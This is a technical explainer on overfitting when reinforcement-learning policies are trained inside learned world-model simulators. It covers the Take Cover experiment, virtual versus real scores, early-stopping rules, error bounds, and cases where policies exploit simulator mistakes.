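# Overfitting to a learned simulator: when to stop training a policy in an imagined environment

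## How a policy is trained in a learned simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. At each time step, the program receives an observation of its environment, such as a camera image, and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the program may receive a reward, a number that measures success. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Most policies are neural networks, but a policy can also be a linear map, which multiplies the observation by a table of weights. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting situation to an end, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way. Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the average return.

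This takes a great many rollouts, and outside games they tend to be slow, expensive or dangerous. A *learned simulator*, which most of the literature calls a *world model*, offers a cheaper place to practise. It is a model, trained on recordings of the real environment, that predicts what follows each action. The policy receives a prediction in place of a real observation, responds with an action, receives the next prediction, and so on. The whole procedure is a loop:

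1. Record real experience: run some policy, often a random one, in the real environment and store its observations and actions.
2. Fit the simulator to the recordings.
3. Train the policy inside the simulator.
4. Test the policy in the real environment. If it falls short, add the new recordings to the old ones and go back to step 2.

An easy task may need only one pass, but a hard one needs several because a random policy never reaches most of the situations a skilled policy will encounter.

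Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, surveys uses for such simulators. In robotics, video-generation models predict what a camera would show after a robot's movements, and a second model that reads images and text judges whether the task succeeded. Robotics groups have used these pairs to plan, to evaluate policies and to improve them, in some cases with far less real data than training on the robot requires. Language models play the customer for customer-service agents. For agents that operate a computer, a simulator can generate an application's screens, so a mistaken click doesn't move real money. In machine-learning engineering, where one action can take days of training, a language model can estimate the outcome without running the code. This is a position paper, so part of what it describes is proposed rather than already in use. Yang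 recommends that agents practise mostly in the simulator and act in the real world occasionally, for fresh data and validation.

### The Take Cover experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a small, well-documented example of training a policy in a learned simulator. Most earlier work had learned a model of the environment but still trained the policy in the real one. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), states the aim of replacing the real environment entirely.

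The test case was Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The game gives no explicit reward, so the score is the number of time steps the player stays alive. A rollout lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute of play, and the task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive rollouts exceeds 750 steps. A random policy survives about 210 steps.

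To collect data, a random policy played 10,000 rollouts of the real game. Two neural networks trained on these recordings then made up the simulator. The first, an image encoder, compresses each frame into a *latent vector* of 64 numbers, and it learns to do so by reconstructing the frame from those numbers. The second is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a hidden state $h_t$, a running summary of what has happened so far. From the current latent vector $z_t$, the action $a_t$ and the hidden state, it predicts the next latent vector and whether the player dies ($d_{t+1}$):

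$$P(z_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

The simulator predicts the latent vector as a probability distribution, a mixture of five Gaussians. A mixture can represent distinct alternatives, such as a monster firing or not firing, that a single Gaussian would blur together.

The policy, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the controller, has only 1,088 parameters, compared with about 6.1 million in the two networks combined. It has one weight for each of the 64 latent numbers and one for each of the 1,024 numbers in the recurrent network's memory. The controller squeezes the weighted sum of these numbers into the range from −1 to 1, then chooses left, stay or right depending on which third of the range the result falls in.

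A rollout in the simulator starts from the latent vector of a recorded opening frame. At each step, the controller computes an action, and the recurrent network uses it to predict a distribution over next latent vectors. The program draws one vector from that distribution and adds a step to the score. The rollout ends when the predicted probability of death passes 50%. The program doesn't need to draw an image or run the game engine.

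Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with CMA-ES, the covariance-matrix adaptation evolution strategy. In each generation, this method draws a population of candidate weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution, scores them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored best. It needs only the final score of each rollout. They used a population of 64 and averaged each candidate's score over 16 rollouts, for a total of 1,024 virtual rollouts per generation.

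Ha's *world models experiments* (2018), a guide to reproducing the work, reports that 200 generations of training take four to five hours on a 64-core machine. Over those generations, the controller goes through about 205,000 virtual rollouts, twenty times the number recorded in the real game. In a companion car-racing task, the controller trained in the real environment and used the learned networks only to process its observations. That training took around three days for 150 to 200 generations. Because the tasks differ, the comparison is only a rough one, but it shows the appeal of training without the real environment.

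The best Take Cover controller averaged 959 steps over 1,024 rollouts in the learned simulator. It then averaged 1,092 steps over 100 rollouts in the real game, with a standard deviation of 556. No controller had trained in the real game, which had been used only to record the random policy's play.

### Virtual score and real score

Those two averages estimate two different quantities. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $T$ for the real environment's *transition rule*, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. Write $\hat{T}$ for the simulator's transition rule. The *real score* and the *virtual score* are the expected returns of the same policy under the two rules:

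$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; a_t \sim \pi,\; s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

$$J_{\text{virtual}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; a_t \sim \pi,\; s_{t+1} \sim \hat{T}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Yang defines a similar pair, with the reward at the end of the rollout, and lets the simulator estimate the reward and the mix of tasks as well. Take Cover is simpler. Each step survived is worth one point, so the return is the survival time $L$, and its expected value is a sum of survival probabilities:

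$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{t=1}^{2100} P(L \ge t)$$

The simulator therefore affects the virtual score only through the chance of surviving to each step. If it makes death too rare in the situations a policy visits, that policy's virtual score is too high.

For the published controller, the virtual score was instead 133 steps below the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber had deliberately made the simulator harder than the game. If the gap stays the same throughout training, it doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the policy with the highest virtual score also has the highest real score. A gap that changes with the policy can lead to the wrong choice.

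An *epoch* is one round of policy training, which in CMA-ES is one generation. If $\pi_k$ is the policy after epoch $k$, the *best stopping epoch* is the $k$ at which $J_{\text{real}}(\pi_k)$ is highest. The training program measures $J_{\text{virtual}}(\pi_k)$ at every epoch but never measures $J_{\text{real}}(\pi_k)$.

### Early stopping and the missing validation set

The idea of stopping training early comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. Engineers measure the network's average error on the examples it learns from, called the *training loss*, and on examples they have set aside, called the *validation loss*. Both fall at first. Later, the training loss often keeps falling while the validation loss begins to rise, because the network is overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in its training examples. Early stopping means ending training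 at that point and keeping an earlier version of the network.

Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, starts from a textbook recipe: set aside a third of the data, check the error on it every few epochs, stop at the first rise, and go back to the weights from the previous check. Real curves are too bumpy for that. One of Prechelt's passes through 16 local minima before severe overfitting sets in at about epoch 400, and the best point is epoch 205. More tolerant rules wait for stronger evidence. One of them uses the *generalization loss*, the percentage by which the current validation error $E_{va}(t)$ exceeds the lowest value so far, $E_{opt}(t)$:

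$$GL(t) = 100 \cdot \left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

One rule stops training when this passes a threshold. Another stops it after the validation error has risen over several successive five-epoch strips. Whichever rule is used, the result is the set of weights with the lowest validation error, so the program has to save a copy of the best weights during training.

Software libraries often call this tolerance *patience*. According to the *early stopping* documentation for Deeplearning4j, a Java library, a patience of N means that training stops after N epochs without an improvement in the best validation score. In the university lecture *Early stopping*, Khapra explains that with patience $p$, a run that stops at step $k$ returns the model from step $k - p$. Greater patience takes more computing time. Across 1,296 training runs, Prechelt found that slower stopping rules improved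 performance on unseen examples by about 4% on average and took about four times as long.

For a policy in a learned simulator, the virtual score corresponds to the training loss and the real score to the validation loss, except that higher scores are better, whereas lower losses are better. In supervised learning, the validation set is data the engineer already has, but a policy trained in a simulator has no equally convenient counterpart. Recordings set aside from the real game can't directly replace it, because they show what followed the random policy's actions, and a trained controller takes other actions and reaches other states. The recordings can be used to test the simulator's predictions near the situations they contain, but not to calculate the controller's score.

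More virtual rollouts do not provide a validation set for detecting overfitting to the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber re-scored their best candidates over 1,024 rollouts, which guards against choosing a candidate that was merely lucky in its original 16, but all 1,024 come from the same simulator and share its errors. The natural validation set is the real environment, though every check there uses some of the real rollouts that the simulator was meant to save.

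In the Take Cover run, the decision to stop was made without such checks. In *world models experiments*, Ha advises readers to stop after about 200 generations. His own run continued to nearly 1,800 with little further benefit. The guide recommends monitoring the run with a plot of performance inside the simulator, and the policy is tested in the real game after training. A plateau in that plot is a good reason to stop paying for computing time, but it doesn't show the best epoch to stop at, which could be before or after the plateau.

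### Three processes with separate stopping points

"Stopping early" can refer to any of three processes, one nested inside another or following it. In Take Cover they had these settings:

| Process | One round of it | Length in Take Cover | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the simulator | One pass through the recordings | 1 pass for the encoder, 20 for the recurrent network | A number of passes set beforehand |
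| Training the policy | One generation of 1,024 virtual rollouts | About 200 generations advised, nearly 1,800 in Ha's run | The experimenter's decision |
| A single rollout | One time step | At most 2,100 steps | Death, or the step limit |

Overfitting a simulator to its recordings is ordinary supervised overfitting, and held-out recordings will reveal it. To guard against it, Ha and Schmidhuber encoded each frame as a small distribution of latent vectors and drew a new sample from it for every training batch, so that the recurrent network could not memorise particular values. Even if the simulator's own training stops at the right point, the simulator is still an approximation, and a policy can train in it for too long. The best stopping epoch refers only to the policy's training. Ending a rollout sooner changes how many future steps the score covers, while the policy's training continues.

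### Injected randomness and model error

People call a simulator "unpredictable" when someone has made it more random, and also when it is wrong about the real environment. These two conditions affect training differently.

*Injected randomness* is unpredictability that the experimenter adds on purpose. In Take Cover, the experimenters added it by raising the *temperature*, which controls how the program draws the next latent vector from the predicted distribution. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the distribution as the network learned it. Above 1, unlikely outcomes are more common, the fireballs fly less regular paths, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the published controller at 1.15, and the code described in *world models experiments* uses 1.25.

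*Model error* is the difference between the simulator's predictions and the real environment's behaviour. The Take Cover simulator could not keep track of the exact number of monsters. Ha and Schmidhuber report that it also occasionally produced sequences that broke the laws of the game, such as fireballs that faded away when the player moved in a certain way.

Randomness and error can each occur without much of the other. At a very low temperature, the simulator became almost deterministic but badly wrong, because its monsters stopped firing. A simulator of a dice game should be random, and it has no error if it gives each face the correct probability. Raising the temperature above 1 makes the simulator less faithful to what it learned about the real game, but the experimenter chooses how much randomness to add and can reduce it later.

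Nobody chooses the model error, and its size is unknown where there are few recordings. Averaging over many virtual rollouts removes most of a lucky draw's influence on the score, because the same draw is unlikely to recur in the next rollout. Averaging does not remove a systematic model error, which recurs whenever the policy returns to the same situation.

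## Why the virtual score can rise while the real score falls

A policy's *gap*, $G(\pi)$, is its virtual score minus its real score. Rearranging gives

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = J_{\text{virtual}}(\pi) - G(\pi)$$

Training in the simulator raises the virtual score without accounting for the gap between it and the real score. Because the virtual score is the real score plus this gap, training rewards an increase in either one equally. For example, it rewards a policy change that adds ten steps of survival only in the simulator as much as one that adds ten steps in both environments.

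From one epoch to the next, the change in the real score is

$$\Delta J_{\text{real}} = \Delta J_{\text{virtual}} - \Delta G$$

If the virtual score rises by 30 steps while the gap widens by 45, the real score falls by 15. Around the best stopping epoch, the real score is briefly flat because the gap is growing as fast as the virtual score. After that, the gap grows faster, so the real score falls. The virtual score can keep rising smoothly throughout.

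A better simulator makes the gap smaller, but it may not remove the conflict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks two policies in one order and the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. If a small change to a policy raises one score and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. The paper proves that these pairs are almost unavoidable. If the available policies include every small adjustment around some starting policy, and neither environment gives all of them the same score, the simulator is exploitable unless it ranks every pair of policies in the same order as the real environment, including ties. The result holds even among policies that are already close to the best.

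The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the policy can adjust its behaviour in each state separately, which a linear controller with 1,088 weights cannot do. It shows only that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists. Whether training moves from the better policy to the worse one, and how much the policy's real score falls as a result, depends on the task.

### The usual order of progress

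At the start of training, most candidates do badly in both environments. In Take Cover, a controller that dodges fireballs survives longer in both the simulator and the real game, and this skill accounts for most of the early differences between candidates. Once nearly all the candidates can dodge, their real skill is similar, and the remaining differences in their virtual scores come increasingly from quirks of the simulator.

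A little statistics makes this more precise. Suppose the real scores of the candidates in one generation have standard deviation $\sigma_R$, their gaps have standard deviation $\sigma_G$, and the correlation between the two is $\rho$. If the program selects candidates by virtual score, the expected real gain per point of virtual gain is the slope of a regression of real score on virtual score:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_G}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_G^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_G}$$

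The values below are invented to show how the slope behaves:

| Stage | $\sigma_R$ | $\sigma_G$ | $\rho$ | Real steps gained per 100 virtual steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Late | 20 | 50 | 0 | 14 |
| Early | 100 | 50 | −0.6 | 108 |
| Late | 20 | 50 | −0.6 | −12 |

With no correlation between the gap and the real score, the real gains shrink towards zero but never become losses, so the real score levels off. For it to fall, the changes that produce simulator-only gains must also lower the real score. That is plausible for a small controller, since the same weights produce both the trick in the simulator and the dodging. In the last row, candidates with larger gaps tend to have lower real scores, and selecting by virtual score makes the policy worse. The same correlation did no harm early on, when real skill varied much more.

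This order is common but not guaranteed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes a three-state example in which a single number $\theta$, the probability of choosing a particular action, describes the whole policy. If one of its transition models is the simulator and another is reality, the virtual score rises throughout as $\theta$ increases, while the real score falls until $\theta$ reaches about 0.3 and then rises. Stopping early would be a mistake in a run that began near zero. With a different model as reality, the real score falls over the whole range, so the best policy is the one training started with. Take Cover was much like this at very low temperature, where the monsters never fired and there was no useful skill to learn before the misleading gains began.

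### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

In their first Take Cover experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the controller had learned an odd way of moving. In some virtual rollouts, its movements kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. In others, its movements triggered the error that makes fireballs fade away.

The controller's inputs also included the recurrent network's memory, which inside the simulator largely determines what happens next, including whether a monster fires. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to all the internal states of the game engine. The controller's actions feed back into the network and change its memory, so a search over the controller's weights can find actions that push the memory towards states in which no fireball appears. In the real game, the network still runs and gives the controller the same inputs, but the next frame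 comes from the game engine, which the network's memory cannot influence.

If a simulator wrongly predicts that an action leads to death, the policy learns to avoid that action and may miss an opportunity, but if it wrongly predicts survival, the policy learns to repeat the action. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan et al., 2020) defines model exploitation as the second case, where optimisation finds the parts of the state space in which the model is mistakenly optimistic. Even a simulator whose errors average out to zero over all situations can give a trained policy far too high a score, because training does not sample all situations evenly.

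A single error in the simulator can be enough to raise the virtual score while the real score falls. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the simulator allows a move through a wall. The shortcut reaches the goal in three steps, while the permitted route takes seven. In the paper's experiments, simulators trained on 500 recorded moves predicted between 84% and 88% of transitions correctly, depending on the size of the maze. A policy rewarded for arriving quickly can exploit any remaining error that opens a wall on the way to the goal. However, the experiments measured only the simulators' errors, not how much real score a policy lost by exploiting them.

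The Take Cover observation is good evidence that exploitation happens, because the behaviour was visible in the rollouts and impossible in the game. But it has a similar limit, since Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how many rollouts were affected and give real scores only for finished controllers. Without a curve of the real score by generation, we can't tell when the behaviour appeared or how much it lowered the real score.

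### Moving away from the recorded data

A simulator is usually most accurate in situations that resemble its training data. Ha and Schmidhuber think that a policy that succeeds in the simulator but fails in reality has usually reached states far from that data. The recordings for Take Cover came from a random policy that survived about 210 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 108, so very few of them can have lasted 900 steps. A good controller spends most of its rollout past the point where a typical recording ended.

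A low validation loss on recorded data therefore offers limited protection. It averages the simulator's errors over the states and actions in the recordings, while the gap between the virtual and real scores depends on the errors over the states and actions that the current policy produces. Suppose the simulator is wrong 0.1% of the time in familiar situations, which make up 99% of the recorded data, and half the time in rare ones, which make up the other 1%. Its average error on held-out recordings is about 0.6%. If a policy spends half its time in the rare situations, the simulator's average error rises to about 25%, roughly forty times higher.

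The virtual score can rise while the real score falls even if the simulator stays the same. At epoch 10 the policy may still behave much like the random one, so the validation loss is a fair guide to the simulator's accuracy. By epoch 200 the policy may behave so differently that the loss is no longer a fair guide.

Supervised models can also meet unfamiliar data after training, but here optimisation pushes the policy towards it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed recordings, describes policies that move to unfamiliar states and actions because the model wrongly predicts higher returns there. It separates two sources of accumulated error: the new policy acts differently from the one that made the recordings, and the model's predictions differ from what would really follow.

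### Small errors over long rollouts

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next one. If every step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and the rollout never recovers, the chance that it has gone wrong by step $n$ is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each step has an independent 1% chance of sending a rollout permanently wrong, about 39% of rollouts will have gone wrong after 50 steps, 63% after 100, and over 99.9% after 750, the Take Cover target. Even with a 0.1% chance per step, more than half would have gone wrong by step 750. Real errors are neither independent nor always permanent. A fireball in slightly the wrong place may miss the player anyway, and the next few frames may hide the mistake.

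Whether small errors fade or grow depends on the environment and the policy. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse a deterministic environment in which each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. They combine the sensitivity of the environment and the policy into a single factor $L$, which limits how much one step can stretch an existing difference between the predicted state and the real one. The difference after $t$ steps is then at most

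$$\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1})$$

With $L = 0.9$, this never exceeds ten times the single-step error. With $L = 1$, it reaches 100 times the single-step error after 100 steps, and with $L = 1.1$, about 138,000 times. In practice, sensitivity can be high when a robot touches an object. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the predicted and real paths can separate quickly after contact, even when the single-step error is small. If a gripper's position differs by a millimetre between the two environments, it may catch the edge of a cup in one and miss it in the other.

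*WoVR* (2026), a paper on training robot policies in learned simulators, describes how prediction errors accumulate as the simulator runs on its own output, and how the policy can then exploit them. Accumulation alone does not favour high virtual scores, because a rollout that drifts away from reality may drift towards a worse outcome, but it gives the policy more errors to exploit. In a survival task, the chains of predictions also grow longer as the policy improves with training, because a better policy survives longer in the simulator. Shorter rollouts would limit this, but they would cover less of the future.

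### Selecting lucky candidates

The training program estimates each candidate's virtual score from a limited number of rollouts, then selects the candidates with the highest estimates. Some of those estimates are high by luck, so the candidates that look best are, on average, not as good as they look. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

In Take Cover, with 64 candidates and 16 rollouts each, the effect was potentially large. The published controller's survival time in the simulator had a standard deviation of 546 steps. The average of 16 rollouts therefore has a standard error of $546/\sqrt{16} \approx 137$ steps. If all 64 candidates were equally good and their averages followed a normal distribution, the highest would be about 2.34 standard errors above the true value:

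$$2.34 \times 137 \approx 320 \text{ steps}$$

In a plot of each generation's best candidate, a controller that really survives 918 steps would appear to survive almost 1,240. The gap of about 320 steps is a rough estimate, because real candidates differ in quality and the cap of 2,100 steps skews the distribution.

Re-scoring a candidate over 1,024 new rollouts reduces the standard error to about 17 steps. Some selection bias remains, because Ha and Schmidhuber's virtual score of 959 was the highest of several such re-scorings. Their results table lists 918 for what appears to be the same controller, because the real scores are identical. Chance could account for the difference.

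As long as each generation uses new random draws, this kind of luck inflates the recorded score by a roughly constant amount and, unlike a simulator error, doesn't by itself lower the real score. But late in training, when the candidates are nearly equal, chance decides more of the ranking, so selection becomes less effective and the policy may change without improving. Reusing the same draws in every generation is worse, because the policy can learn to suit them.

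Choosing the policy with the highest virtual score is still unsafe when there are enough rollouts to remove luck from the scores. Among candidates with equal real scores, the one with the highest true virtual score also has the largest gap (virtual score minus real score), and extra rollouts only identify that candidate more reliably.

### How large the gap can be

The *simulation lemma*, which dates back to Kearns and Singh (2002), bounds the gap between the virtual and real scores in terms of the simulator's single-step error. It applies to an infinitely long task with *discounting*, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The simulator and the real environment must have the same states, actions, starting distribution and rewards, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The current state must also contain everything relevant to what happens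 next.

The lemma measures single-step error by *total-variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest such distance between $\hat{T}$ and $T$ over all states and actions, then for every policy

$$|J_{\text{virtual}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

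The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference between the two scores as a discounted sum of single-step errors along a rollout. The future return from any state is between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in the next state's distribution can change the expected return by at most $\gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Summing this bound over every step, with discounting, multiplies it by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

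With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the highest possible return is 100 and the lemma's error bound is 99. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about the real return, even though the simulator's probability for any event is off by at most one percentage point.

The true worst case is less extreme. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the smallest bound that always holds. When the rewards are exact, it becomes

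$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For the same numbers, this is about 50 out of 100, and a simple example reaches it. Suppose a player earns one point per step while alive and has a 1% chance of dying at each step, but the simulator leaves out death. The virtual score is 100 and the real score is about 50. A simulator whose monsters never fire makes the same type of error.

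Both bounds use the worst error anywhere, even in states that no policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that instead averages the error over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the simulator, though its constant is twice as large. This version is more useful for understanding training because it changes with the policy. The bound is small while the policy stays in familiar situations, and it grows if training moves the policy towards situations that the simulator predicts badly.

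*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the simulator's worst-case error to derive a limit on the *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we want to guarantee that no policy outscores another by more than one point in the simulator while trailing it by more than one point in the real environment. With a single-step error of 0.01, the paper's formula guarantees this only for effective horizons up to 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps would need an error of about 0.0001. Exceeding the limit is not necessarily unsafe, but the guarantee no longer covers every possible simulator with that error.

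### Errors in learned rewards

Take Cover's reward is a fixed rule, but in many other tasks a second model has to predict the reward, and it makes mistakes of its own. Timor and colleagues separate the two sources of error. For deterministic environments, they prove that

$$|J_{\text{virtual}} - J_{\text{real}}| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

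Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest error in a predicted reward. The *Lipschitz constants* $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how strongly the next state, the reward and the action respond to a small change in their inputs. The result requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ to be below 1, so it doesn't cover environments where small differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

The bound depends on the policy's sensitivity, $L_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.8$, $L_r = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.2$, it multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by about 79. If training makes the policy a little more reactive, so that $L_\pi$ rises to 0.3, the second multiplier increases to about 183. The simulator is as accurate as before, but the same errors can now produce a larger gap between the virtual and real scores.

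Actual gaps are often far below these upper bounds. Timor and colleagues checked the inequality in 525 artificial test cases, all with deterministic dynamics. It held every time, but in the median case the actual gap was only 1.5% of the bound. In a few cases the gap came within 0.1% of the bound. An engineer could not use the formula to predict a particular policy's gap, let alone choose the epoch at which to stop training.

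Another of their experiments suggests that dynamics errors are harder than reward errors to reduce with more data. They trained both models on increasing numbers of examples from an artificial control task and measured mean squared error on held-out data. Ten times as many examples cut the reward model's error to about a ninth of its earlier value, but the dynamics model's error only to about four fifths. The dynamics model had to predict a whole state and the reward model only a single number, and the exact rates depend on the networks and the task.

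Timor and colleagues also distinguish random errors in the reward from systematic ones. They study REINFORCE, a training method that uses sampled rollouts to estimate the *gradient*, the direction of change in the policy's weights that would raise the return most steeply. If each observed reward includes independent noise that averages zero, the estimated gradient is still correct on average. The noise adds variance to the estimate, but this extra variance is at most proportional to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of rollouts. Noisy rewards can therefore be worth using if they make it possible to run more rollouts.

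A systematic error in the reward behaves differently. Let $B(\pi)$ be the total amount that it adds to a policy's expected return. Even when the rollouts come from the real environment, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{\text{variance of one estimate}}{K} + \|\nabla B\|^2$$

More rollouts shrink the first term but not the second. If the error adds the same amount to every policy's return, $\nabla B$ is zero and training is unaffected. If it adds more for some policies than others, it pulls training towards those policies, however many rollouts the program averages.

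## How to tell whether a training run has passed its best point

The best stopping epoch is visible only in the real score. To find it, researchers can plot the virtual and real scores of the same saved policies on one chart, with the number of policy updates, or epochs, on the horizontal axis.

To draw the chart, an engineer saves a copy of the policy every few epochs and scores each copy again in both environments. The virtual scores logged during training are a poor substitute. With CMA-ES, they may be the scores of each generation's best candidate, which luck could inflate by about 320 steps in Take Cover. Many recent systems also retrain the simulator during the run, so the logged scores come from different versions of it. Scoring every saved copy in the same version makes the scores comparable.

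From one saved copy to a later one, four combinations matter. The numbers below are invented, in steps of survival:

| Virtual score | Real score | Gap | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| +60 | +40 | +20 | Continue, because training still helps |
| +60 | 0 | +60 | Stop to save computing time; the real score has levelled off |
| +60 | −30 | +90 | Return to the earlier copy, because the run has passed a peak |
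| −40 | −30 | −10 | Return to the earlier copy and look for a fault in the training |

Exploitation raises the virtual score, so it can't explain the last row by itself. More likely causes are updates that are too large, too few rollouts to rank the candidates, or a simulator that changed partway through. The slope of the real curve is a better way to tell the good case from the bad ones than the gap between the curves, which widens even in the first row, where the policy improves, and narrows in the last, where it gets worse.

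That slope is hard to measure. Real scores in Take Cover had a standard deviation of 556 steps, so with 100 real rollouts per copy, the difference between two copies' average scores has a standard error of about 79 steps. A fall of less than about 160 steps could easily be due to chance. Detecting a fall of 50 steps with the same confidence would take nearly 1,000 real rollouts per copy.

The highest score on a noisy curve is also likely to overstate the policy's true performance. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes a game-playing policy that looked like the best of its group when it won 45% of its test games, but won 34% of fresh games. An equally good policy at the next epoch would probably have scored below 45% on the original test, so the chart would have shown a decline even though the policy was no worse.

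### A large gap without a fall

The published Take Cover controller scored 133 steps lower in its deliberately hard simulator than in the real game. A good policy can therefore score higher or lower in the simulator than in the real environment, and so can a policy that has always performed too poorly to get worse.

Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, reports an example of the second kind. This is a preprint from March 2026 by a single independent researcher. It uses DreamerV3, a widely used method in which the policy acts in the real environment, the simulator learns from the stored experience, and the policy trains on the simulator's rollouts. The task is AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets almost no reward along the way. These are averages over five random seeds, with the ratio worked out from the two reward columns:

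| Real steps taken | Reward in the simulator | Reward in stored real experience | Ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.15 |

The preprint's main result is that simulated reward reached about 50 times the real reward at 500,000 steps. But the ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, so it doesn't indicate a turning point. The policy never learned the task. Its real return stayed below 0.05, with no fall from an earlier peak, and the reward in the stored experience rose slowly. The simulated and stored rewards also reflect different behaviour, because the stored experience includes attempts by older policies, while the simulated rollouts come from the current one.

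Khassanov proposes using the last column, *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, as an early warning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In DreamerV3, it compares the simulator's prediction of the next latent state with an estimate that also uses the real observation. Khassanov interprets a falling value as growing overconfidence, and reports that the fall comes about 50,000 steps before the gap opens, with a correlation of −0.91.

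The warning may not be reliable, because KL divergence also falls when a simulator is simply getting better at prediction. And any two quantities will correlate strongly if one falls steadily while the other rises. The preprint's table, including its starting row, gives a correlation of about −0.86 between KL divergence and the gap even with no time lag. To show that the signal works, an experiment would need to count false alarms, using runs in which the KL divergence fell but the real score stayed healthy. In the preprint's version of the task with frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05, so sparse rewards probably contributed a lot to the problem.

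### Runs in which the real score fell

Kieto's experiment has the clearest measured fall in real-game performance. The game is a multiplayer online battle arena, where two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes and try to destroy each other's base. The policy controlled one team and trained only in the simulator, in rollouts of 1,400 time steps. After every update, it played 60 real games from each side of the map against a fixed opponent. Only the games from one side are informative, because no policy ever won from the other side, not even the opponent when it played against itself.

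In two runs with different learning rates, the policy climbed to about 30 wins out of 60, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Kieto reset the policy to an earlier version and resumed training, but the drop recurred, leading to nine resets across the two runs. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the drop kept recurring and a fall from 30 wins to eight is more than four standard errors. Each run used a single seed, though, and the evidence comes from one game and one opponent.

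Lowering the learning rate made each update about a third as large, but the collapse took the same number of updates. Both runs also kept retraining the simulator on the policy's newest real games, which didn't prevent the collapse either.

Kieto reports that during the collapse in the slower run, real wins had a correlation of 0.23 with reward in the simulator, 0.16 with deaths and −0.10 with towers destroyed. The virtual reward therefore seems to have carried almost no information about the collapse. Kieto instead describes steady progress in the simulator while the real score fell, which would be the third row of the table of patterns. But a virtual score that rose steadily as the real one collapsed should have a strong negative correlation with real wins, not a weak positive one.

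Behaviour in the real games was much more informative. As wins dropped, so did kills (a correlation of 0.84) and deaths (0.82), and games ran until time expired. The policy had begun to avoid fights. This scored well in the simulator because the reward included a penalty for dying and the simulator gave too much reward for experience gathered in safety. When Kieto removed the penalty in a test with one seed, the collapse came about ten updates later than it had with the penalty.

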